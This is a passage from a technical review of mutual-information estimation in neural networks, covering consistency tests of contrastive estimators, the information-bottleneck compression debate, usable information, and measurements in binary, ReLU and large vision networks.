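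They compared three contrastive estimators, which shared one critic architecture, with the estimate from three generative models, for which they used variational autoencoders.

| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed |
| MINE | passed | failed on MNIST | failed |
| Three generative models | failed | failed on CIFAR-10 | ratio close to 2 throughout |

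The contrastive estimators gave a ratio close to 2 only when very few rows were visible. With many visible rows, where the information was large, the ratio fell to 1, as if a second image added no information. The generative estimate instead failed when the information was small.

The generative approach's failure is expected, because it subtracts large, inexact losses. Suppose the models' errors add 10 nats to the estimate for each image. With no rows visible, the estimate is 10 nats instead of zero. If the visible rows carry 100 nats, the estimate is 110 nats for one image and 220 for two, so the ratio is exactly 2 even though both values are wrong.

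The ceiling of log K is enough to explain the InfoNCE result. The table gives the best possible InfoNCE values, in nats, with K = 64, for an activation that exactly copies an input whose values are equally likely.

| True information per input | InfoNCE, one input | InfoNCE, two inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.36 | 2.65 | 1.94 |
| 4.16 | 3.59 | 4.15 | 1.15 |
| 8.32 | 4.15 | 4.16 | 1.00 |

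The data-processing ratio is 1 in every row because the redundant copies do not change a perfect critic's output. An estimator that has reached its upper limit therefore passes this test on any data.

Song and Ermon also replaced the hidden rows with random changes to the MNIST digits, which they enlarged by up to 20%, rotated by up to 20 degrees or shifted by up to 3 pixels. They counted any data-processing ratio up to 1 as correct in this test.

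| Estimator | Data processing: scaled | Rotated | Shifted | Additivity: scaled | Rotated | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MINE | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.41 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| Three generative models | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.89 | 1.58 | 1.28 |

InfoNCE's six identical ratios are a sign of saturation. The generative estimate was almost perfectly additive when rows were hidden, but not when digits were rotated or shifted.

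### Repetitions with other estimators

In *DEMI*, Liao, Moyer and colleagues (2020) repeated the tests on MNIST with InfoNCE, three versions of SMILE and their own estimator, also called DEMI. DEMI averages a classifier's log odds over matched pairs, which makes it the same in principle as InfoNCE-anchor with K = 1. Most of the methods did well on the independence and data-processing tests, although SMILE without clipping was erratic. None passed the additivity test, and the ratios for InfoNCE and DEMI fell to 1.

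Nothing limits DEMI's estimate to log K, so its failure needs another explanation. Song and Ermon suggested that the training objective may saturate. Once a classifier gives every matched pair log odds of 10, its loss on those pairs is only 0.00005 nats, and training hardly raises the scores further. The scores may then level off at about the same value for one image as for two, in which case the estimate would depend on how long training lasted as well as on the mutual information. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) reports the same pattern on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Almost all the estimators it tested passed the first two tests, and none was additive.

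Diffusion estimators have done better. Franzese and colleagues found that every version of MINDE did very well on all three tests on MNIST, and Yu and colleagues report that MMG also passed them, with settings matched to MINDE's. Franzese and colleagues first compressed the images with an autoencoder and ran the diffusion model on the compressed codes, so their results are not fully comparable with those of critics trained on raw pixels. It is also unclear what the estimates measure. If the codes vary continuously, the true mutual information between an image and its visible rows is infinite. A diffusion estimate would still be finite, because the noise level never starts at exactly zero, and the ratios could be 1 and 2 whatever the starting noise level.

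In their work on INFO-SEDD, Foresti and colleagues ran the tests on DNA sequences. A parameter ρ sets the strength of the dependence, from none at 0 to its strongest at 1, so the estimates should rise as ρ increases.

| Estimator | ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| NWJ | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
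| SMILE | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| INFO-SEDD, conditional version | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The NWJ estimate drops to zero for four settings and then jumps to 0.70 nats. The zeros look like failed training runs, and they show that a contrastive bound can also fail these tests when the mutual information is small. A researcher who measured only at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 would have concluded that the dependence had vanished.

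### Limits of the tests

Passing these tests is weak evidence of accuracy. An estimator that always returned half the true value would pass all three, and so would a formula that ignored the pixels and counted the distinct visible rows. *Amortized Vine Copulas for High-Dimensional Density and Information Estimation* (2026) calls such tests a sanity check for this reason, and gives an example of one that is too easy. Stretching a variable's scale does not change mutual information, but both of the estimators it examines replace values with ranks first, so they pass automatically.

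Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it, and a researcher can run the same tests on a layer's activations. The estimate should be zero after the researcher shuffles which activations are paired with which inputs. Adding a later layer's activations to the earlier layer's should not change the estimate, because the network computes the later ones from the earlier ones. Combining two unrelated inputs into one, and their activations likewise, should double the estimate. If the estimate hardly rises, the estimator has reached its limit, and similar values for two layers are not evidence that the layers carry similar amounts of information.

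### An encoder that cannot lose information

A contrastive bound often rises while a network trains. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such a rise means that the network has come to carry more information, using networks in which the true information could not change.

They cut each MNIST digit into a top half X₁ and a bottom half X₂ of 392 pixels each, and passed the halves through two encoders, g₁ and g₂. Both encoders were invertible networks with 30 layers, so for any weights

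I(g₁(X₁); g₂(X₂)) = I(X₁;X₂).

The right-hand side is finite because neither half determines the other. Tschannen and colleagues trained the encoders to raise the InfoNCE or NWJ bound on the mutual information between their outputs, using batches of 128 and a bilinear critic. To measure how useful the encoder outputs were, they trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from g₁(X₁) alone. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of the top half is about 85% accurate.

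Training raised both bounds on test images, and the classifier's accuracy rose too. The true mutual information was the same for every choice of weights, so the bounds rose only because the gap between them and the true value shrank. The encoders had rearranged the pixels into a form that a bilinear critic could match. The encoders and the critic can also be viewed as one large critic that compares the original halves and that improved with training.

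Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder of the same design to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to recognize. The classifier's accuracy fell well below the 85% for raw pixels, even though the encoder was still invertible and so lost no information. They compare this to compressing an image as a PNG file, which preserves every pixel but would probably make the image harder for a linear classifier to classify.

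In another experiment, the estimate rose even though the true value could only stay the same or fall. The encoders could now discard information, but their outputs began as almost exact copies of their inputs, so mutual information started at its maximum. Tschannen and colleagues added the same faint random noise to both halves, which made the noise part of the shared information. During training the bounds and the accuracy rose again, while the encoders became steadily harder to invert because they were shrinking the noise, which does not help to recognise digits.

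These experiments measured the information between two encoded halves, but the same reasoning applies to I(X;T), the information between an input and a layer. If a bound for a layer rises during training, the layer may carry more information about the input, or the same information may have become easier for the critic to use. In a deterministic network with discrete inputs, the true value is usually constant, which leaves only the second explanation.

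How a researcher builds batches can also shift a bound. Tschannen and colleagues generated pairs of correlated numbers in which all the pairs in a batch shared a random offset. The true mutual information was 0.02 nats, and the InfoNCE and NWJ estimates both exceeded it. Within a batch the offset is fixed, which makes the mutual information 0.83 nats, so the critic was trained on a different problem. Batches of tokens from a single document could cause the same error.

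### Better estimates without better representations

Tschannen and colleagues found that tighter bounds can produce less useful features, which is evidence against the idea that contrastive training works by increasing mutual information. A small neural network as critic gave a higher NWJ value than a bilinear critic, but its features were hardly better than raw pixels for classification, while the bilinear critic's features were clearly better. They also trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one to reach the same bound, 2 or 4 nats. The convolutional encoder gave much better features, even though the two did equally well when trained on the labels directly.

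Similarly, Ryu and colleagues found that InfoNCE-anchor gave no better image features than InfoNCE, although it is the more accurate estimator. Ordinary logistic regression on single pairs, which also learns the true density ratio, produced worse features than either, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 about four percentage points lower. But Liao and colleagues had found DEMI's features slightly better than InfoNCE's in a different training scheme, so the evidence on logistic regression is mixed. The anchor helped where the task used the density ratio itself. In predicting which proteins interact, InfoNCE-anchor ranked a true pair above a false one 80% of the time for one type of protein and 97% for another, compared with 77% and 95% for logistic regression.

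In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025) defend the link between self-supervised training objectives and mutual information. They derive the main design features of many popular training methods from the Donsker-Varadhan bound, including methods that never compare an image with mismatched ones. They acknowledge that the derivation rests on idealised assumptions that deep networks do not satisfy globally. Even if the derivation is correct, a higher value of the objective does not necessarily mean more information. With invertible encoders, the objective is a bound on mutual information, but it rises during training even though the mutual information stays constant.

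### Usable information

The main reply to these results is that a bound with a restricted critic or decoder measures something worth knowing, though not mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give that quantity a definition. One chooses a family V of decoders, such as all linear ones. Each decoder f can predict X from the activations, or from a blank input if there are none. The family's two entropies are the lowest losses it can reach:

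H_V(X|T) = min over f in V of E[−log f(x|t)]

H_V(X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(x|blank)].

The usable information is the improvement that the activations bring:

I_V(T→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|T).

Xu and colleagues also require that any prediction a decoder can make from some t be available without t, so that the decoder can ignore the activations. This guarantees that usable information is never negative. Usable information is zero if X and T are independent, and equals the mutual information if V contains every possible decoder.

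Every critic also defines a decoder, so restricting the critics restricts the decoders. But the value of a contrastive bound also depends on how the formula handles the normalizing term and, for InfoNCE, on K, so it is a less pure measure of usable information than a decoder's loss.

### How processing can increase it

Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, each with a value of +1 or −1. Unit a responds to something unrelated to brightness. Unit b equals a if the image is bright and −a if it is dark.

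| a | b | Image | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | bright | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | bright | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | dark | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | dark | −1 |

If all four rows are equally likely, the two units together determine the brightness, so they carry log 2, or 0.693 nats, about it. Let V be the set of logistic regression decoders, which compute a weighted sum s = w₁a + w₂b + c and turn it into a probability of "bright". The loss is log(1 + e^{−s}) for a bright image and log(1 + e^{s}) for a dark one. Over the four rows, the exponents average zero whatever the weights are. Since log(1 + e^z) is convex, the average loss is at least log 2. Guessing gives the same loss, so the usable information is zero.

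If the next layer computes a × b, a decoder can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by putting a large enough weight on that unit, so the usable information rises to 0.693 nats. The mutual information is 0.693 nats at both layers.

The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information, and Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does but which no reader can use until it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. On this reading, the estimates that rose with depth in ResNet-50, and those that rose in the invertible encoders, correctly measured what a small critic could use.

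### Gains and costs of reporting it

The largest advantage of usable information is that it can differ between layers when mutual information cannot. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on videos of moving digits. The motion was deterministic, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. With a neural image model as the decoder, usable information fell as the frames got further apart, and the researchers used this to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart. At greater distances, usable information varied irregularly, probably because the model overfitted.

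It is also easier to estimate. If every log-probability in the family lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N pairs is within

4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ)/N)

of the true usable information. R measures how well the family can fit random noise, and typically shrinks as 1/√N. With B = 10, 10,000 pairs and 98% confidence, the second term is 0.61 nats. Nothing in the formula grows exponentially with the mutual information. However, the theorem assumes that the researcher finds the best decoder in the family. *Data Checklist* points out that this is not certain for neural networks.

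The guarantee does not contradict the limit of 2 log N on certified mutual information, because usable information can exceed mutual information. In the 20-dimensional Gaussian example, the true mutual information is 10 nats. For linear decoders that predict each coordinate with a fixed variance of ½, Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information equals the explained part of the total variance, which here is 0.632 × 20 = 12.6 nats. This variance fits predictions made with T much better than predictions made without it, so H_V(X) is 3.1 nats above the true entropy, while H_V(X|T) is only 0.4 above the true conditional entropy. With a variance of 1, H_V(X) is exactly the entropy of X, and the usable information is 6.3 nats, the same as the Barber-Agakov bound for that decoder. Usable information is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the family can describe the inputs correctly without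 the activations.

Unlike mutual information, I_V also depends on the direction. A family may predict T easily from X but not X from T, so I_V(T→X) and I_V(X→T) can be very different. A low I_V does not show that the information is absent. Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. On three data sets, that family predicted the attribute poorly from the features, but other families could still extract it.

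A value in nats therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the decoder family, the training procedure and the inputs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) warns against treating a decoder's average result on part of the data as the usable information for that part, because the decoder was trained on a different distribution. Comparing layers of different widths raises a similar problem, since a linear decoder for 4,000 units has ten times as many weights as one for 400.

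An estimate that rises from one layer to the next is an error if it is meant to measure mutual information, but may be correct if it is meant to measure usable information. Giving the decoder both layers at once is still a valid consistency test for usable information. If the decoder family can ignore the added activations, the estimate from both layers must be at least as high as from either layer alone, and a lower value means that training failed to find the best decoder.

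## Measurements in small networks during training

From 2017, researchers argued over whether a network discards information about its inputs as it learns. The dispute became a test of the methods for measuring this information, because the answer changed with the activation function, the amount of noise and the estimator, even in networks small enough to study exhaustively.

### The reported fall in input information

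The claim that networks discard information came from the information bottleneck theory, according to which a good layer keeps what it needs to predict the label Y and discards everything else. An ideal layer would minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how much a nat of information about the label is worth. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested whether ordinary training produces such layers. Their inputs were 12 binary numbers, which gave 4,096 equally likely patterns, and a fixed rule assigned each pattern one of two labels. They trained 50 tanh networks from different starting weights, with layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2.

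The information was measured by dividing each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal cells and counting how the 4,096 patterns fell into them. Since the patterns were the whole population, the counts had no sampling error, and the result depended only on the choice of cells.

During the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. After about 350 epochs, the binned I(X;T) fell slowly for most of the remaining training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches. They argued that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers also lost information about the label in the late phase. They said the finding needed checking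 on larger problems.

The true I(X;T) could not have fallen this way, because in a deterministic tanh network it is constant at log 4,096, or 8.3 nats, for almost all weights.

### The role of the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the fall with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the range between the smallest and largest activations during training into 100 bins. With these changes, the binned information rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

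They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a standard Gaussian input by a weight w and applies the activation function. The table gives the binned information for this unit in nats. The cells have width 1/15, so 30 of them cover the range of tanh.

| Weight w | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 3.38 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 3.54 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 4.71 |

With a small weight, all the activations lie near zero and occupy only a few cells. As the weight grows, the tanh activations spread over all 30 cells and then pile up in the two outermost ones, and the measured information falls toward log 2, or 0.69 nats. ReLU sends half of the inputs to zero and spreads the other half more widely as the weight grows, so once the weight is large, each tenfold increase adds about 1.15 nats. The true mutual information is infinite in every row. Weights usually grow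 during training, and this growth is enough to make the measured information rise and then fall with tanh, and rise steadily with ReLU.

Saxe and colleagues also used a kernel density estimator, which places a Gaussian around each activation vector, on networks trained on MNIST. The estimated mutual information again fell in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks, except in their final sigmoid layer. The nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues gave similar results on the small task. The fall in tanh networks therefore appears with several estimators, but all of them depend on the distances between activations, so their agreement does not show that the mutual information fell. The ReLU results contradict the claim that compression is a general feature of training.

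Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the proposed cause of the fall, the randomness of training on batches. They obtained a comparable fall with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step and so has no random batches. The drop in the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had linked to compression, also occurred in networks whose binned information did not fall. A fall was also not tied to good performance on new data. Neither of two deep linear networks showed a fall, although one generalised well and the other overfitted, while a badly overfitted tanh network did show one.

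In another experiment, only some of the input coordinates affected the label. The layer's information about the irrelevant coordinates fell during training, while its information about the whole input could keep rising. This happened while the network was learning the labels, not in a separate later phase. A network can therefore filter out irrelevant details without reducing the total I(X;T), and measuring the information about a chosen part of the input can reveal this filtering.

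Shwartz-Ziv (2021) continued to defend the two phases in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Tishby, and derived a new Gaussian bound on compression. The thesis also includes work on infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks, where many information quantities have exact formulas or computable bounds. Geiger notes that the experiments in that work showed no compression phase, although overfitting coincided with a rise in I(X;T). Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, five found no fall in I(X;T) during training and nine found one only in some settings.

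Changing the cells could also change the result. Geiger describes work by Chelombiev and colleagues, who adapted the cells to each layer at each epoch. Depending on the starting weights, the binned information rose and then fell, fell and then rose, only rose, or stayed constant. In ReLU networks, the information fell if training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

### Noise in every hidden layer

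Goldfeld and colleagues looked for compression in their noisy networks, where I(X;T) really can change during training. Their sampling estimator is a difference between two entropies:

Î = ĥ(T) − (1/n) Σ ĥ(T | X = xᵢ).

Each term is the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians. The Gaussians are centred on activations recorded before the layer adds its noise, and each has the same variance as that noise. The first term uses activations from n different inputs, and the second uses activations from repeated runs of a single input. The mixtures have known densities but no formula for their entropy, so the researchers estimate it by drawing new points from each mixture and averaging the negative log-density, which adds very little error.

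For activations between −1 and 1, Goldfeld and colleagues proved that the expected error is at most

[8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√n),

where d is the number of units in the layer, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c is a fixed constant. The term cᵈ accounts for the exponential growth with layer width.

For their version of the Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby network, they used 4 × 10⁶ samples instead of the 4 × 10⁹ needed to guarantee an error of at most about 0.8 nats. This raises the error bound by a factor of √1000, to about 25 nats. The information in this network cannot exceed 8.3 nats, so the bound is too loose to be useful at that sample size. The bound covers the worst possible input distribution, and the real error was probably much smaller, since larger samples gave the same estimate.

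The noisy tanh network, with σ = 0.005 and a test accuracy of 97%, lost information during training. To see why, Goldfeld and colleagues plotted the activations of a layer with three units. From about epoch 80, the activations for inputs of the same class began to cluster, and the information fell. It fell further as the tanh units saturated and pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations. The noise hides the differences within a tight cluster, as in the four-input example.

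To test this explanation, they retrained the network with weight regularization that pushes the rows of each weight matrix towards being perpendicular and of length 1. Most units no longer saturated, no tight clusters formed, and information no longer fell, apart from small fluctuations early in training. Test accuracy was slightly higher, at 98%. In the unregularized network, the loss on new data began to increase at around epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were still losing information. Neither change occurred in the regularized network. In this comparison of two versions of one small network, the version without compression generalized better.

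Clustering can also occur without saturation. A noisy network with no nonlinear activation function, which reached only 89% accuracy, also lost information as inputs gathered into clusters and the layers projected them into fewer dimensions. A noisy ReLU network lost almost no information, because its units clustered many inputs at zero but spread the others further apart, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

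### Why binned entropy follows clustering

In a deterministic network, the binned information is the entropy of the cells, H(round(T)), so it is high when the inputs spread evenly over many cells and low when they gather in a few.

If a layer places each of the 4,096 inputs in its own cell, the binned entropy is 8.3 nats. If training then gathers the inputs into two equal clusters, each spread evenly over eight cells, the binned entropy drops to log 16, or 2.8 nats. If each cluster shrinks into one cell, it drops to 0.69 nats. As long as no two inputs have exactly the same activations, the mutual information is 8.3 nats in all three cases, and binning with sufficiently small cells would give that value. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned curves for the original deterministic network approached a constant 8.3 nats as they made the cells smaller.

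Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned entropy and the estimated mutual information rose and fell together in the noisy networks, although their values differed. Binning hides the differences between activations in the same cell, much as noise does. But noise inside the network destroys information that later layers would otherwise receive, whereas binning recorded activations affects only the measurement. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had measured a real change in the geometry of the activations and mistaken it for a loss of information.

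Clustering lowers the binned entropy, but so does shrinking all the activations towards a single point, which also puts them in fewer cells, as Geiger points out. The binned entropy also depends on the number of units. Geiger cites an experiment by Schiemer and Ye on a network with layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units. The binned information was lower at the third layer than at the fourth throughout training, although the true information cannot increase from one layer to the next. With 30 cells per unit, a layer of two units has only 900 cells, which limits its binned information to 6.8 nats, while a layer of 12 units has more than enough cells for each input to have its own.

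In wide layers, binning fails even to detect clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and sorted each unit's activations into two bins, negative and positive. For 10,000 images, the binned entropy was about 9.21 nats, or log 10,000, at every layer and every epoch. Yet images of the same digit were moving closer together. After one epoch, distances within a class were clearly separated from distances between classes in the two fully connected layers. In the first of these layers, the entropies of single units also fell by an average of at least 0.002 nats per epoch, or about a quarter of a nat over the 128 epochs.

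### MINE applied to layers

In *Direct Validation of the Information Bottleneck Principle for Deep Nets*, Elad, Haviv and colleagues (2019) applied MINE, the Donsker-Varadhan estimator of Belghazi and colleagues, to the layers of deterministic networks. They added Gaussian noise to the activations for the measurement only. As the noise shrinks to zero, the true mutual information grows without limit, which gives a partial check on the estimator. On a three-layer network with random weights, ordinary MINE failed this check, gave inconsistent results and often did not converge.

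They fixed this by putting a copy of the network inside the critic. The critic passes x through this copy to get the clean activations, then only has to test whether t is close to them. With this change, the estimate grew without limit at zero noise and decreased steadily as they added noise. This check does not show that the estimate was accurate at any particular noise level. Since the noise was known, the two-sided bounds of Poole and colleagues would also have worked, without a trained critic.

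As for the dispute, Geiger reports that Elad and colleagues saw no fall in I(X;T) during training on MNIST unless they used weight decay. The noise explains why weight decay matters. They used a fixed noise variance of 2. For a single unit with Gaussian activations of standard deviation s, the noisy information is then

½ log(1 + s²/2).

This is 1.97 nats for s = 10 but only 0.20 nats for s = 1. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which shrinks the activations and lowers the estimate. The conclusion therefore depends on the fixed noise and might not hold if the noise were scaled to the activations.

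Their estimates also seem to have been too low. According to Geiger, the estimated information about the digit reached only 1.5 nats by the end of training. Elad and colleagues report 97.7% accuracy for conventional training, and by Fano's inequality, a layer of a network that classifies ten equally common digits with that accuracy must carry at least 2.1 nats about the digit.

They mainly wanted to use the estimates to train networks. They trained one layer at a time to increase its information about the label while limiting I(X;T) with noise. On 1% of MNIST, test accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 85.1% without the limit and 85.8% with conventional training. This shows that the penalty on I(X;T) was useful, but not that the estimates were accurate. With fixed noise, the penalty discourages widely spread activations, which may help regardless of the penalty's exact value in nats.

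Geiger also describes a study by Jónsson and colleagues, who applied MINE to a larger convolutional network, apparently without adding noise. They saw compression from the first epoch in the deep layers and little or none in the early ones. By the end of training, some layers appeared to carry more information about the label than about the input, which is impossible because a layer gets all its information about the label from the input. Without noise, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite, so the estimates must have reflected the limits of the critic, and there is little reason to expect the same pattern from another estimator.

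### Decoders and a variational autoencoder

Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, used decoders instead of critics. They trained PixelCNN++ models, which predict an image one pixel at a time, to reconstruct images from the hidden layers of a ResNet, a deep convolutional network. They reported two stages of learning and a late fall in information about the input, both when the ResNet learned to classify images and when it learned to reproduce them as part of an autoencoder.

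The fall means that the decoder's loss rose, either because the layers lost information or because their activations became harder for this kind of decoder to use. The autoencoder result favours the second explanation. An autoencoder's later layers are a decoder, and training teaches them to reconstruct the image more accurately, so a different decoder might well have shown a rise. Geiger reports that Darlow and Storkey limit their claim to usable information. This narrower claim could hold even if another decoder showed a rise, but it is as much about PixelCNN++ as about the ResNet.

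Geiger calls the results of these variational studies "entirely different". The MINE study of a convolutional network found the strongest fall in mutual information in deep layers, while Darlow and Storkey found it in early ones. The networks and data sets also differed, so the estimators may not explain all of the disagreement.

Stricker, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2024), in *Energy-Efficient Information Representation in MNIST Classification Using Biologically Inspired Learning*, compared networks after training instead of following them during it. They trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise the digits 1, 2 and 6, using ordinary backpropagation, a version restricted to sparse and nonnegative weights, or a learning rule modelled on the brain. They then froze the hidden layer and trained the encoder of a variational autoencoder on top of it. The encoder turns the activations into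 a noisy Gaussian code Z with half as many coordinates as the layer has units. Their measure is the average KL divergence between the distribution of codes for one image and the distribution for all images. The results, converted to nats, were:

| Hidden units | Backpropagation | Restricted backpropagation | Brain-inspired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 88 | 51 | 36 |
| 100 | 302 | 151 | 137 |
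| 200 | 360 | 279 | 258 |

Most of these values exceed the information that the code can carry about which image in the data set produced it. MNIST has 70,000 images, so this information cannot exceed log 70,000, or 11.2 nats. An average divergence of 360 nats is possible only if a simpler distribution, such as a fixed Gaussian, replaces the true distribution of all the codes. The result is then a rate, which is an upper bound on the information and can be very loose.

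The rate also depends on the noise in the code. Stricker and colleagues removed the usual penalty on information, which would have discouraged the encoder from reducing its noise. With 200 hidden units, halving the noise in all 100 coordinates of the code can add up to 69 nats to the rate without any change in the hidden layer. They concluded that their brain-inspired learning rule stores less information than backpropagation, and the order of the measured rates is the same at all four widths. But they tried no other estimator, and an encoder with different noise could change the gaps or even the order. The networks also differed in accuracy. With 10 hidden units, the brain-inspired rule reached 64%, compared with 99% for backpropagation.

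### Binary networks, where counting can work

If every unit can only be on or off, the activations are discrete, and I(X;T) is finite and equal to H(T). A researcher can estimate it by counting how often each pattern of activations occurs, without dividing the activations into cells or adding noise. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) first established how many units this method works for.

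They drew 1,000 samples of D independent coin flips, estimated the entropy by counting patterns, and compared the estimate with the true value, which a simple formula gives. The two begin to differ at about D = 8. Eight fair coins have 256 patterns, and the standard first-order formula gives a shortfall of about 255/2,000, or 0.13 nats, out of 5.5. As D grows, the estimate levels off at log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, because every sample shows a different pattern, while the true value reaches 13.9 nats at D = 20. From theory and these tests, they concluded that counting is reliable for up to about seven binary units with 800 samples and ten with 10,000.

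Earlier studies of binary networks had often exceeded these limits. One used 60,000 images to measure layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible patterns. If the estimate for such a layer starts near log N, it may not show part of any later fall, because the true value could have started much higher.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on the original 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured mainly layers of up to ten units. In a large majority of the experiments, the average information over the last 50 epochs was at least 25% lower than the highest value at any point in training. In one network trained on MNIST, the information ended slightly above log 10, or 2.3 nats, which suggests that the layer was using little more than one pattern per digit. No later layer can distinguish inputs that share a pattern, so this is a real loss of information, unlike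 the fall in a deterministic tanh network.

The measure is positive whenever the information peaks before the end of training, and in the binary networks that Nothnagel and Geiger examined in detail, it peaked at the first epoch. This is not quite the late phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. Random starting weights spread the inputs over many binary patterns, but in a tanh network they leave the activations near zero, in only a few bins. The initial rise in the older experiments may therefore also have been a product of binning. Results also differ among binary networks. Geiger's review describes work by Nguyen and Choi on networks whose units switch on and off at random with known probabilities, so the information could be calculated exactly. On the same 12-bit task, it rose throughout training.

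The binary networks also provided a better test of whether compression helps a network generalise. For each type of network and layer, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between the final information and validation accuracy across different starting weights and strengths of weight decay. Of the 19 correlations, 12 were significantly positive, so less information went with lower accuracy, though two of these came from layers too wide for reliable counting. Four were significantly negative and three were not significant. The strongest correlations were 0.86, for a network with a narrow layer trained on FashionMNIST, and −0.76, for a different network trained on MNIST. A layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant details or details the task requires, and I(X;T) alone does not distinguish the two.

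### Activation patterns in ReLU networks

A ReLU network also has discrete patterns, each defined by which units are positive. All inputs with the same pattern lie in one region of the input space, where the network is a linear function plus a constant. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses these regions instead of cells chosen by a researcher. It estimates the information the region carries about the label, not about the input, by counting how many examples of each class fall into each region.

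Across 75 small networks, these counts correlated closely with three established estimators (0.89 to 0.92). They also rose with depth on all three data sets, but the definition of a region guarantees this. The pattern at each layer includes the patterns of all the layers before it, so each layer can only divide the regions further. The rise is therefore not evidence that deeper activations carry more information about the label.

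Counting is reliable here only if most regions contain several examples. In wide networks, nearly every example has its own region, so the estimate reaches the entropy of the label regardless of what the network has learned. Standard corrections for small samples did not solve this. Merging regions with nearly the same linear function brought the estimate below the label entropy in networks with 7 or 15 units per layer, but hardly changed it in networks with 50. An estimate of information about the input would similarly reach log N for N examples, as it does for binary networks.

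A control experiment in the paper shows that a high value can be misleading. After training on randomly shuffled labels, a network with three layers of 25 units classified only 15.9% of new examples correctly. Its regions still appeared to carry 1.69 of the possible 1.83 nats about the true labels, because examples of the same class lie close together in the input space and any fine enough division mostly separates the classes. In a network with five units per layer, shuffling the labels lowered the estimate from 1.35 to 0.98 nats.

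## Measurements in large vision and language models

Counting activation patterns stops working beyond about ten binary units, and a layer of a large network can have thousands of real-valued units. Most studies of such networks therefore measure something other than I(X;T), such as how well a decoder reconstructs part of the input, and few use variational bounds. For language models, a theorem also gives the true value of I(X;T) in exact arithmetic, which changes how several published estimates should be interpreted.

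### How much of its own input each convolutional layer keeps

A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, sampled such patches from nine standard image networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. At every convolutional layer they took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct it from the layer's output at that location. They scored the decoder on 8,000 other images with

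R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches).

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of the networks, reconstruction was almost perfect at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but R² was only 0.1 to 0.4 at the deepest such layer. In MobileNetV2, R² fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the final layer. Compression explains more of this pattern than depth does. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression by counting the directions that hold 98% of the variance in a layer's patches and dividing by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet-50, each with 1,152 inputs per patch and 128 outputs, show the effect of compression.

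| Layer, in order of depth | Directions per output channel | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
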